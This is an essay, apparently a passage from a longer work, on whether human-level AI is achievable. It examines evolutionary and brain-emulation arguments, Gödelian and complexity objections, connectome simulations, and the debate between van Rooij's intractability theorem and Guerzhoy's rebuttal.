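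The gap could be wider still, because the estimate covers only brains. The animals also had bodies and a physical world to live in, which nature did not have to simulate. If artificial evolution needed a realistic simulation of that world, it would take enormously more computation. Shulman and Bostrom think a simpler environment, designed to reward abstract reasoning, would probably work better. The computation needed would grow even more if intelligence was hard to evolve, because an engineer might then have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one success. The evolution anchor is therefore a safe upper limit only if Earth was not exceptionally lucky.

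We can infer much less from the comparison about whether engineers can build intelligence by other means. When engineers train a neural network, they calculate how each adjustable number affects the error and change all the numbers together, which is a far more efficient search than waiting for useful mutations. Present systems do a great deal with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used, which is some evidence that engineers can skip most of evolution's work. But these systems learn largely from text and pictures that people made, and the figures for training compute do not include the computation evolution used to produce those people.

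## Whether a physical brain can be modelled or copied

An engineer who copied a brain would not have to repeat evolution's search, because the thing that evolution found is already there to examine. Chalmers, replying to critics of his original paper, admitted that doubts about luck and complexity leave the evolutionary argument with a secondary role. He gave the main role to the emulation argument:

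1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses these terms as he does in his evolutionary argument, so "before long" means within centuries. He defines a machine as a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, so it would be odd if the brain were not. He supports premise 2 by pointing to the progress of biology. He also claims that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone wants, and can therefore simulate anything made up of them. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because an emulation approximately reproduces the brain's behaviour and he measures intelligence by behaviour.

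The argument is attractive because people could copy a brain without understanding intelligence. Chalmers suggests that they could emulate a brain by brute force, then develop a theory of intelligence by experimenting on the emulation.

### Where the critics object

The philosopher J. R. Lucas rejects premise 1. He argued in 1961 that a theorem by Kurt Gödel shows that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reject premise 2, because they think no computational machine could emulate human thought. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block reject premise 3. Block described a machine that converses sensibly by looking up stored replies, and he denied that it would be intelligent.

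Chalmers uses a behavioural standard to set aside Searle's argument, and Block's can be set aside by the same standard. An emulation also differs from Block's machine because it reproduces a brain's internal processes as well as its outputs.

Chalmers replies to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus that the artificial system need not be a classical computer. Dreyfus attacked the idea that thinking consists of following rules for handling symbols. He did not rule out a mechanical brain that works in another way, such as one made of many simple units with connections of varying strength. Modern neural networks are roughly of this kind.

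Allowing for machines that are not computers preserves the conclusion but makes it harder to support. If the brain is computable, engineers can use ordinary computers, which they already know how to make and improve. If it depends on a process that no algorithm captures, someone has to discover that process, learn to control it and arrange it as the brain does. Chalmers's main reason for premise 2 does not cover this case, because it depends on computers being able to simulate the microphysics.

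Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI, argues that people belong to a higher computational class than ordinary computers, and that no computer can create a system of a higher class than its own. Chalmers answers that the mathematics limits only what a computer can do with its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. A computer could send computable instructions to laboratory equipment, which could then assemble a device that exploits a noncomputable process. He also doubts that computational class measures intelligence. Mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine could be more intelligent than any of them without belonging to a higher one.

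### Gödel's theorem and its use against machines

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove. The sentence amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". Lucas argued that if someone showed him a machine and claimed that it matched his mind, he could construct the machine's Gödel sentence and see that it was true, so he would know something the machine could not prove. He concluded that no machine could be his mind, because he could do this to any machine. Penrose later developed the argument at length.

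Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out what the Gödelian argument assumes. The person must never endorse a false statement of the relevant kind, or must at least be entitled to trust the system. The person must also be able to see why this trust implies that the Gödel sentence is true. Finally, the machine meant to capture all of the person's mathematical ability must be a single fixed machine, not a series of improving ones.

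The assumption about trust is the weakest. A Gödel sentence is only sure to be true if its system is consistent. If someone gave you a billion lines of code and said they described all your mathematical reasoning, you would have no practical way to tell whether the code was consistent, and since people make mistakes, it might well not be. You could still say that if the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, but the system can normally prove that as well. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, also doubts that people can know the Gödel sentence of every consistent system. He adds that even if they could, getting around in the world might require only computation. The argument concerns an idealised mathematician, and most of what a brain does is not mathematics.

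### From physical to computable, and from computable to feasible

Defenders of premise 2 sometimes appeal to the Church–Turing thesis. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others tried to define an algorithm precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* recounts that their definitions looked very different but all picked out the same functions. The thesis is that these are the functions anyone can calculate by following a step-by-step procedure, and that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer with unlimited memory, can calculate all of them. At the time a "computer" was a person who did sums for a living, and the thesis was about what such a person could calculate with pencil and paper.

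The Church–Turing thesis does not describe what goes on in a person's head. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) examines the best-known attempts to derive a computational theory of mind from the thesis and finds them all unsound. He regards it as an empirical question whether inner computations explain mental capacities.

Premise 2 needs a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis. Copeland and Shagrir, in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, distinguish three such versions. The modest version covers only physical systems that compute. The bold version, in the wording of The Brains Blog's *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any physical system can do. The super-bold version extends this to questions about a system's whole future, such as whether a set of planets will stay in stable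 orbits for ever. Copeland and Shagrir consider it unknown whether any of the three is true. The argument for brain emulation needs something like the bold version to hold, at least as a good approximation.

A physical system need not be computable. A law of nature relates quantities to one another, but that does not guarantee that a finite procedure can work out the consequences. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a standard wave equation can turn a computable starting state into one that no program can compute. Critics of the bold thesis can cite such results, but these results are less damaging than they seem. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) point out in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* that every such proof relies on something infinite, such as unlimited precision. The proofs establish undecidability in models of nature, but nobody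 has shown that it occurs in nature itself.

The logician Robin Gandy argued for a narrower claim, that any deterministic physical assembly of discrete parts is computable, provided that the parts have a minimum size and signals between them have a maximum speed. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak discuss this claim alongside related ideas of Penrose's. Gandy's claim would cover clockwork, but neurons are noisy and their voltages vary continuously. According to Dresner (2008), philosophers often claim that the physical thesis is false, or that it is true only because our universe happens to be a certain way. A brain might therefore be wholly physical and still not computable. A computer could probably approximate it closely enough, since noise would drown out any effect that depended on infinite precision, but this rests on an uncertain assumption about physics.

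A brain could be computable, meaning that a program can describe it, without being a computer. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands illustrate this with the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A program can describe the governor, but few people would say that the governor runs a program. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands add that a governor that ran an algorithm would perform much worse than the real one. The emulation argument requires only that a program can describe the brain well enough.

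A system can be computable and still be infeasible to simulate. On an ordinary computer, a full description of *n* interacting quantum particles with two states each generally takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a human brain has about 10^26 atoms. A quantum computer could avoid this exponential growth, but nobody proposes to simulate a brain atom by atom on any machine. Chalmers's appeal to microphysics therefore supports the claim that an emulation is computable, but not that anyone will be able to run one. A workable emulation has to leave out nearly everything below some level of detail, perhaps the level of neurons and synapses, and it will succeed only if intelligence does not depend on what it leaves out.

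### Not even a bee

Landgrebe and Smith think a model of the brain would be insufficient at any level of detail. They define an agent as an artefact that acts in an open environment based on what it senses there, which includes a self-driving car but not a driverless airport train on a closed track. For intelligence, they borrow a standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted machines that could move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to survive and reproduce. Insects and other arthropods meet this standard. Landgrebe and Smith chose a low standard because if people cannot engineer the intelligence of a bee, they cannot engineer human intelligence either.

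They reject the definition that many AI theorists prefer, which they take from Marcus Hutter. It scores an agent π by adding up its success across all environments μ:

intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, which is at most 1, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count most. Landgrebe and Smith object that a fixed description μ leaves out active perception, such as a predator watching and following its prey. They also think that rewards in nature arrive too erratically for such a sum to represent.

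Their main argument contrasts two sorts of system. Everything engineers build is a "logic system", with three properties. It has a fixed phase space, meaning that the list of variables that describe it does not change. It is ergodic, meaning roughly that, over a long enough period, the time it spends in each region of its phase space is proportional to the region's size, so long-run averages are reliable. And it behaves the same way wherever you put it, within limits. A steam engine doing its job is an example.

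Animals, conversations, weather and traffic are complex systems, which lack all three properties. New variables appear, as when a child learns to swim. Patterns form and dissolve for an open-ended list of reasons, as among children in a playground, so a law can't be derived from observation, however long it lasts. Behaviour also changes with the setting, as when a housefly meets a window pane. Their later book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, lists seven properties in all. The additions include chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones, and a constant supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down.

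They argue that no available mathematics can model such systems well enough for engineering. They say a deterministic model needs a fixed list of variables, which these systems lack. A statistical model, including any neural network, needs training data that represent what the system will do next, and in their view samples from a non-ergodic process never represent this. They conclude that people cannot engineer an agent that deals intelligently with a world full of complex systems.

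They also deny that people could set up conditions in which such an agent evolved. They say Chalmers's evolutionary argument treats evolution and human activity as equivalent. In their view, living things have a built-in drive to survive and reproduce, and nobody knows how to engineer that drive or to model evolutionary pressure outside artificial settings such as a Petri dish. They add that evolution is more complex than any organism it produces, so anyone who could emulate evolution could more easily emulate intelligence directly and would not need to emulate evolution. This last objection applies only to a faithful copy of evolution. Chalmers requires only a process that is similar in the relevant respects and produces an intelligent system, perhaps by a very different route.

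The 2021 paper usefully gives examples that time could test. One is a car in downtown San Francisco that meets a flock of birds crossing the road just as a child runs out after a ball. Landgrebe and Smith argued that no training data could prepare a machine for this. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in San Francisco, though staff can advise them remotely when they get stuck. Another example is conversation, which Landgrebe and Smith said machines cannot learn from recorded conversations. Programs trained on human text now hold long conversations about almost anything, though they still make some mistakes that no person would make. Neither achievement matches a bee looking after itself in a meadow, so they don't refute the conclusion about Brooks's standard. But the reasoning behind that conclusion was also meant to apply to driving and conversation, and machines have done much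 better at both than it predicted.

The mistake seems to be inferring that because nobody can predict this environment, nobody can build something that acts well in it. The Watt governor regulates an engine's speed by responding when the speed changes, without predicting the load.

### Perfect models and muddling through

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds two meanings of "cannot" in the later book: that nobody knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and that no such method could exist. The book supports the first claim but only asserts the second. It compares the second claim to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. But Turing's proof works by contradiction, and the book has no such proof about brains. It says instead that the required advance would have to surpass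 the calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Feynman and Heisenberg ruled it out. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus either.

So at most the book shows that the task is practically impossible with current mathematics. Even so, a practical impossibility that lasted for centuries would defeat most versions of the strong AI claim. Rapaport's other objection matters more here. He denies that AGI needs a perfect emulation, and compares the book's argument to showing that no ladder reaches the moon while overlooking rockets. Human drivers crash, and people miss puns and say the wrong thing in emergencies. There is no generic human brain to copy, so a machine need only fall within the range of human ability. Every model leaves things out, and often it has to, just as a balloonist could not fly if she had to track each atom of gas.

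They have replied in print that their argument does not depend on models being perfect. They say that nobody can model even how a parrot solves a new problem, at any level of exactness, because mathematics describes regularities and these systems are irregular. That is a fair correction, but it makes the claim bolder, because it now excludes useful approximations as well as perfect models. Science has many useful approximations of complex systems, including weather forecasts for the next few days.

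Simon, more generously, grants that some complex systems cannot be modelled accurately, but he notes that approximation can still achieve a lot. The equations for three or more bodies under gravity have no useful general exact solution, yet NASA has landed a spacecraft on an asteroid, collected samples and brought them home. He then reconstructs two arguments.

According to the coping argument, our brains are not computers, because we cope in a world of systems that cannot be modelled, and a computer could cope only by modelling them accurately. Simon replies that this depends on what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, then we do not cope. We cannot tell whether it will rain on our street at three o'clock a month from now, so we pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. If it means getting by as well as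 we actually do, nobody has shown that a computer would need accurate models. Rules of thumb might be enough, and computers are good at following them.

The emulation argument, as Simon reconstructs it, is that the brain is one of the systems that cannot be modelled, so nobody can emulate it, and therefore it is not a computer. Simon replies that simulating a kind of system does not require predicting a particular example of it. Forecasters cannot predict many days ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a real one. Similarly, a simulated brain might fail to predict what Simon himself would choose and still be as intelligent as a person. Nobody can predict what a given artificial neural network will do without knowing the exact strength of every connection, so the unpredictability of an individual brain does not show that it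 is more than a computer. He compares the drum machines of the 1980s, which lacked the fine timing of human drummers but still made music.

His reply would fail if human intelligence in general, and not just one person's quirks, depended on a mechanism that computers cannot reproduce. The coping argument was meant to show such a dependence, but Simon thinks it has not done so. He claims only that intelligence may still have a computational explanation and that brain emulation may still be possible. Whether living things differ in kind from machines is a separate dispute.

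### The worm, the fly and a speck of mouse

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the obvious place to begin copying a brain, because the adult hermaphrodite has only 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and his colleagues in Cambridge published a nearly complete map of the connections between them, known as a connectome. They traced the connections by hand through electron microscope images of very thin slices of the worm, and found roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 electrical junctions and 2,000 links to muscles. Forty years later, no simulation yet reproduces everything a real worm does.

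One reason is that the map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly one affects another, and it doesn't always show whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. In 2023 a Princeton group measured these effects directly by using light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recording how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release molecules that affect cells they have no synapse with. The group's measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the map did.

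Simulations have reproduced some of the worm's behaviour. BAAIWorm, published by a team in Beijing in 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in a virtual body and environment, and the virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a living one does. The team adjusted the connection strengths until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model therefore fits one behaviour well, but this gives little reason to think it would lay eggs, sleep or learn correctly.

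The fruit fly is a more direct test of Landgrebe and Smith's claim, since it is an arthropod. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned the wiring into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. It adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which neurons would trigger feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions. It had similar success with the circuit for cleaning the antennae.

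Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen and Srinivas Turaga, modelled 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections from the connectome but did not specify the properties of the neurons and synapses. They trained the network to detect motion without using any recordings of neurons. The activity of its simulated cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

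These results are impressive because much of the models' behaviour came from the wiring, and they predicted facts that nobody had fed into them. They make it hard to maintain that a simplified model of an animal's brain must fail at once. But they concern only fairly short routes from the senses to the muscles, and one visual task. Shiu's simulated brain does nothing until someone stimulates it. It does not get hungry or learn, and it could not keep a fly alive. Landgrebe and Smith had already granted that mathematics can capture partial processes in animals, so they can accept these results without conceding that a whole fly can be modelled.

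Wiring maps of mammalian brains still cover only fragments. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 80,000 neurons and about 500 million synapses, along with recordings of some 75,000 neurons made while the mouse watched videos. A neural network trained on recordings of this kind could predict how the neurons would respond to new videos. That network is a statistical model of the neurons' activity, not a copy of their wiring. Later that year the Allen Institute and Japanese partners used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped those synapses individually, so the builders filled them in from statistical data about cell types and connections. The simulation shows that computers can handle a network of that size, but not that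 the network works like a mouse's cortex.

The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, divides brain emulation into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections, and simulating the brain and body. No one has yet completed all three for any animal, and the worm shows why a map of the connections alone is not enough. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

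Anders Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 that brain emulation might be possible within decades. Chalmers was sceptical. He expected people to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century, but he allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall organisation, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates, but they are still hard to improve on because nobody knows how much of a neuron's internal detail an emulation has to include.

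## Whether a human-like mind can be learned from data in feasible time

Engineers who train a machine on records of human behaviour don't need to know how much of a neuron's detail matters, because they copy what people do rather than how their brains work. The language models behind chatbots are first trained this way, to predict text that people wrote. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that nobody can make a human-like or human-level mind this way with feasible resources.

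They concede more than Landgrebe and Smith do. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that some program behaves as people do, but they deny that anyone can find such a program in a reasonable time. "Tractable" usually means that some method solves every case of a problem in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n². At n = 100, n² is 10,000, whereas 2^n, which grows faster than any fixed power of n, is about 10^30.

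### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might display in it, and a distribution D determines how often each pair turns up. Situations are strings of n bits (zeros and ones), and behaviours are strings of some other fixed length. The set B contains all possible behaviours, and a smaller set B_s within it contains those that count as human-like in situation s.

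The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. Both δ(n) and ε(n) only have to be non-negligible, which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. If n is 1,000 and d is 1, Dr Ingenia may fail 999 times out of 1,000, and when she succeeds, her program only has to beat random choice by 0.1 percentage points.

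Van Rooij and colleagues set this low standard on purpose. They also give Dr Ingenia data without errors or bias, let her use any learning method, even one nobody has invented yet, and assure her that a suitable program exists. Real engineers have to work with messy data from the internet and have no such assurance. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if Dr Ingenia's problem is intractable, the real problem must be at least as hard.

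### The proof

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program M of size at most k always predicts y correctly: Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
2. No program of size at most k does noticeably better than guessing: Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

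The case has to be specified. With γ = 1/2, the last term in the second case is about 0.001 when n is 100, and less than 10^−30 when n is 10,000.

In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, despite how different they are. This means that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. You can quickly test a given program on the samples, but finding one is hard. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for any NP-hard problem, which amounts to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved this. The theorem about AI depends on a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that also covers methods that use randomness.

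Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. You could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating x as a situation and y as the behaviour, and setting K = k. With two possible behaviours and one right answer, chance is 1/2. You run her method on the samples many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best one. If a perfect program exists, each run has a probability of at least δ(n) of reaching an accuracy of 1/2 + ε(n), so with enough runs at least one will almost certainly reach it. If no program of the permitted size beats guessing, none of the runs can produce one that does. With n = 100, ε = 1/100 and γ = 1/2, the best program would be right at least 51 per cent of the time in the first case and at most about 50.1 per cent in the second, and testing on 100,000 fresh samples would usually distinguish the two.

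An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give an efficient method for Perfect-vs-Chance, so if no efficient method exists for Perfect-vs-Chance, none exists for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem, and they conclude from it that a human-like mind is astronomically unlikely to appear in the next few decades. They add that working piece by piece would not help, because efficiently learning separate abilities and efficiently joining them would amount to an efficient method for the whole.

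### Why a learner has to assume something

Counting the possible functions shows how hard learning is without assumptions. A yes/no function of n bits gives an answer for each of 2^n inputs, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. For three bits there are 256, and for ten bits about 10^308. Examples rule out functions but do not help predict the answers for new inputs. Suppose you have seen the right answers for 1,000 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs. About 17 million functions still fit those answers, and for each remaining input, exactly half of them give "yes".

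Assumptions about structure shrink the search. If you know that the answer depends on only one of the ten bits, there are 20 candidates, and a handful of examples will usually pick out the right one. Dr Ingenia's size limit also helps. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) programs of at most K bits. For K = 1,000, a standard calculation shows that any such program that fits about 70,000 random examples is almost certain to be right at least 99 per cent of the time. The hard part of her problem is therefore finding a program that fits the data among some 2^1,000 candidates, not getting enough data.

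A learner's built-in preference for some functions over others is its inductive bias. Convolutional neural networks, for example, look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, which suits photographs well. A bias that suits one problem may be useless for another. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a game in which one player secretly chooses some of n bits, and the other must train a neural network, by small adjustments, to predict whether an odd number of the chosen bits are 1. For large n, this training almost always fails when the calculations have limited precision. A guess that is wrong about a single bit is no more accurate than a random guess, so the network's errors don't show whether it is getting closer. A learner that knows the form of the rule can find the chosen bits from slightly more than n examples by solving simple equations.

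### Two meanings of D

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that van Rooij and colleagues change the meaning of D. They introduce it as the distribution of what people do in different situations, but in their proof it can be any distribution that the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies and a computer can sample from efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on those other distributions. It then couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof would not reach its contradiction.

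The appendix to their paper does require a method that works for every such distribution. The proof can go through with that requirement, but it shows only that no efficient method learns every efficient function from examples, which computer scientists have taken for granted since the 1980s. Human behaviour could still be learnable, especially since it is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, which exclude most sequences of moves before anyone looks at the data.

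Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to a different task. If you replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to test image recognition, every step of the proof stays the same, because no step uses a fact about people. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. In case someone calls this a lucky success at an intractable task, Guerzhoy adds a trivial example. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell whether the average brightness of an image is above or below the middle of the scale.

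The theorem's low standard also makes its application to people easy to test. If human behaviour were as hard to learn as the worst distributions, no efficient method could beat random choice by a useful margin once situations became complex. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, chose each next piece of text from 50,257 possibilities, so a random guess would have been right about once in 50,000 tries. GPT-2 did far better, and language models generally predict better when they have more of the preceding text, even though the added text makes the situation more complex. Text is only part of human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to language as well as to the whole mind.

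### Hard in general, easy in particular

The theorem is a worst-case result, meaning that every efficient learning method fails on some distribution. Guerzhoy compares this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. SAT is NP-hard, but a fast method always works if the formula is a list of conditions with at most two variables in each. Showing that a particular formula is hard therefore requires examining that formula, and van Rooij and colleagues have not done the equivalent for human behaviour. Guerzhoy adds that nobody has shown human behaviour to be easy to learn either.

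In mathematics too, the difficulty of a general problem can differ from the difficulty of its cases. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty (2024)* points out that the results on the difficulty of finding proofs concern a problem with infinitely many instances. They don't establish how hard it is to prove any particular theorem. In 1996 a program called EQP settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra open since the 1930s. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) suggests that AI and other advances now bring most of the practical benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while encryption remains unbroken. This is a researcher's impression rather than a theorem, but it fits the idea that many useful problems are easier than the worst case.

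Intractability also describes how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, not how many steps a problem of a particular size takes. A method that took 2^(n/1,000) steps would count as intractable, yet for n = 10,000 it would need only about a thousand steps. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on such arguments, similarly objects that they ignore constant factors and the option of adding resources. Van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, write that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI by machine learning. Even a theorem about the right distribution would not support that claim without a figure for the number of steps.

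The proof depends on the size limit K. In the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, no program of size k or less beats guessing, but a larger one might. If Dr Ingenia could return a much larger program, her success would no longer show which case was true, and the proof would fail. Real engineers can often buy more memory. Computer scientists usually give a different reason why learning is hard without a tight size limit. As Fortnow (2026) recalls in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that a method able to learn circuits in general would break cryptography. This is strong evidence that no learner succeeds at everything, but most human behaviour, unlike a code, isn't designed to hide patterns.

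The theorem therefore doesn't give a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr Ingenia's problem easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard, but harder by requiring her method to work for every distribution, and nobody knows which change has the larger effect.

### What a better proof would need

Guerzhoy doubts that the argument can easily be repaired. Proving that human behaviour in particular is intractable to learn would first require a mathematical definition of that behaviour and of what counts as human-like. One possible reply is that people can do almost anything, so the distribution is nearly arbitrary. Van Rooij has stressed on social media that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little, because it still allows strings of symbols that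 no person would be likely to produce.

Another approach would be to find some human behaviour that cannot be learned. People can follow algorithms, including encryption algorithms. If someone encrypts a message with a one-time pad, a random key used once and kept secret, no learner can predict the result. But no other person can either, so this failure would not make a machine less than human. Guerzhoy also doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since their working memory is small. When they use pen and paper, the written steps may become part of the data and make learning easier. Most of the complicated algorithms people follow already exist as computer code, which could be included in a learner's training data.

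An unlearnable part need not spoil the rest. A pseudorandom generator is a procedure that expands a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. Fortnow asks what happens when a model trains on such strings. Training usually looks for a model μ that minimises the average, over strings x drawn from the real distribution D, of

log(D(x) / μ(x)).

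This average is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Fortnow proves that the best efficient model gives every string nearly the same probability. It captures none of the hidden rule and treats the strings as random. He thinks machine learning generally handles complexity this way, by assigning probabilities where it cannot compute the answer. A model of human behaviour could similarly treat someone's passwords as random and still learn how that person talks.

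A better proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to generalize from data. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learner beats every other on arbitrary problems, but for any particular computable function a good learner exists. Even if a search without assumptions is infeasible, a learner whose bias suits human behaviour might succeed. Nobody has proved that engineers cannot find that bias, although they may never do so.

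Van Rooij and colleagues also dispute a narrower claim, that AGI is inevitable. They argue that nobody can justify it without a tractable procedure that provably finds a human-like program. Guerzhoy agrees that inevitability hasn't been proven. But someone who thinks AGI is likely doesn't need a proof, just as an engineer can reasonably expect a bridge to stand without a theorem about all bridges.

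### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues call existing AI systems "decoys", meaning systems that look human in casual tests but behave quite differently in careful ones. They infer this from the theorem, reasoning that because engineers made these systems in a feasible time, the systems cannot be solutions to an intractable problem and must be wrong in exponentially many situations.

The inference holds only if the theorem covers human behaviour in particular, and even then we can't infer the size of the errors from their number. If describing a situation takes 100 bits, there are about 10^30 possible situations. A system that was wrong in one in a million of them would be wrong in about 10^24, yet few people would ever notice. Experiments are needed to find out how far current systems differ from people.

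The strength of the claim has varied. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting a talk van Rooij gave that February, includes the qualification that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". In the Dutch trade publication Computable, van Rooij calls human-level AGI "impossible". Van Rooij and Guest wrote in a preprint of their article that AI systems cannot possibly approximate human cognition in any reliable way, but later softened this to "cannot realistically". They restate the theorem there without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. They grant in a footnote that AI systems may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks, but this concession is awkward because the proof does not distinguish narrow tasks from broad ones.

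Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) also praised van Rooij and colleagues for writing their argument as a proof, which let him find exactly where it goes wrong. He found that many other arguments against language models, once stated precisely, also reduce to the claim that human-level language cannot be learned from a feasible amount of data.

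Van Rooij and Guest give another argument for the decoy thesis that does not depend on the theorem. People could predict the tides from tables long before anyone could explain them by the pull of the moon, and the tables still do not explain why tides occur. A digital clock and an analogue clock show the same time but work differently. Likewise, a machine might reproduce human behaviour without revealing how human thinking works.

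This is a good reason not to treat a chatbot as a theory of the mind without further evidence. Researchers disagree about how strongly this caution applies. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, argue that progress in AI can help psychologists build theories that cover natural behaviour outside simple laboratory tasks. Tremblay (2026), in *Shared Minds*, reviews research on people and AI systems and concludes that both seem to rely on statistical processing, association and approximation. This resemblance is broad, and the two could still work very differently.

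The dispute matters less to an engineer, because the strong AI claim is about what a machine can do. A decoy that could do everything a person can would satisfy it, and the machine would not have to behave like a person. Chess programs play far above human level without choosing human moves, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. The AI-by-Learning problem is about imitating people from examples, so the theorem does not directly cover learning through self-play.

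### What evolution had to solve

Evolution produced human-like minds with finite resources, which would be puzzling if producing them were computationally intractable. Guerzhoy argues that this poses a dilemma for sceptics who think minds are physical. If a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, and producing such creatures is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event occurred. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that such an unlikely event occurred.

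Guerzhoy mentions the observation selection effect but gives it too little weight. The effect removes most of the surprise from the luck.

A third possibility is that evolution never faced a problem like Dr Ingenia's. It had no records of human behaviour to imitate, and it did not need a method that would work for every distribution. It kept whatever survived and reproduced, and on one planet the result happened to include people. An intractability result about imitation does not directly apply to that process. Van Rooij and others had already argued, in a 2020 paper led by Patricia Rich, that some explanations of how people think efficiently merely move the intractable problem from the mind to evolution, which must then find the efficient shortcuts.

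Children are a more direct challenge to the claim that human behaviour cannot be learned. A child learns to talk from a few years of experience, so some learner has a bias that suits human language. Part of that bias must come from the genome, which has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes. So a fairly short description of a suitable learner exists, at least given a cell and a body that can use it. But a short program can be hard to find even when we know it exists, as Perfect-vs-Chance shows.

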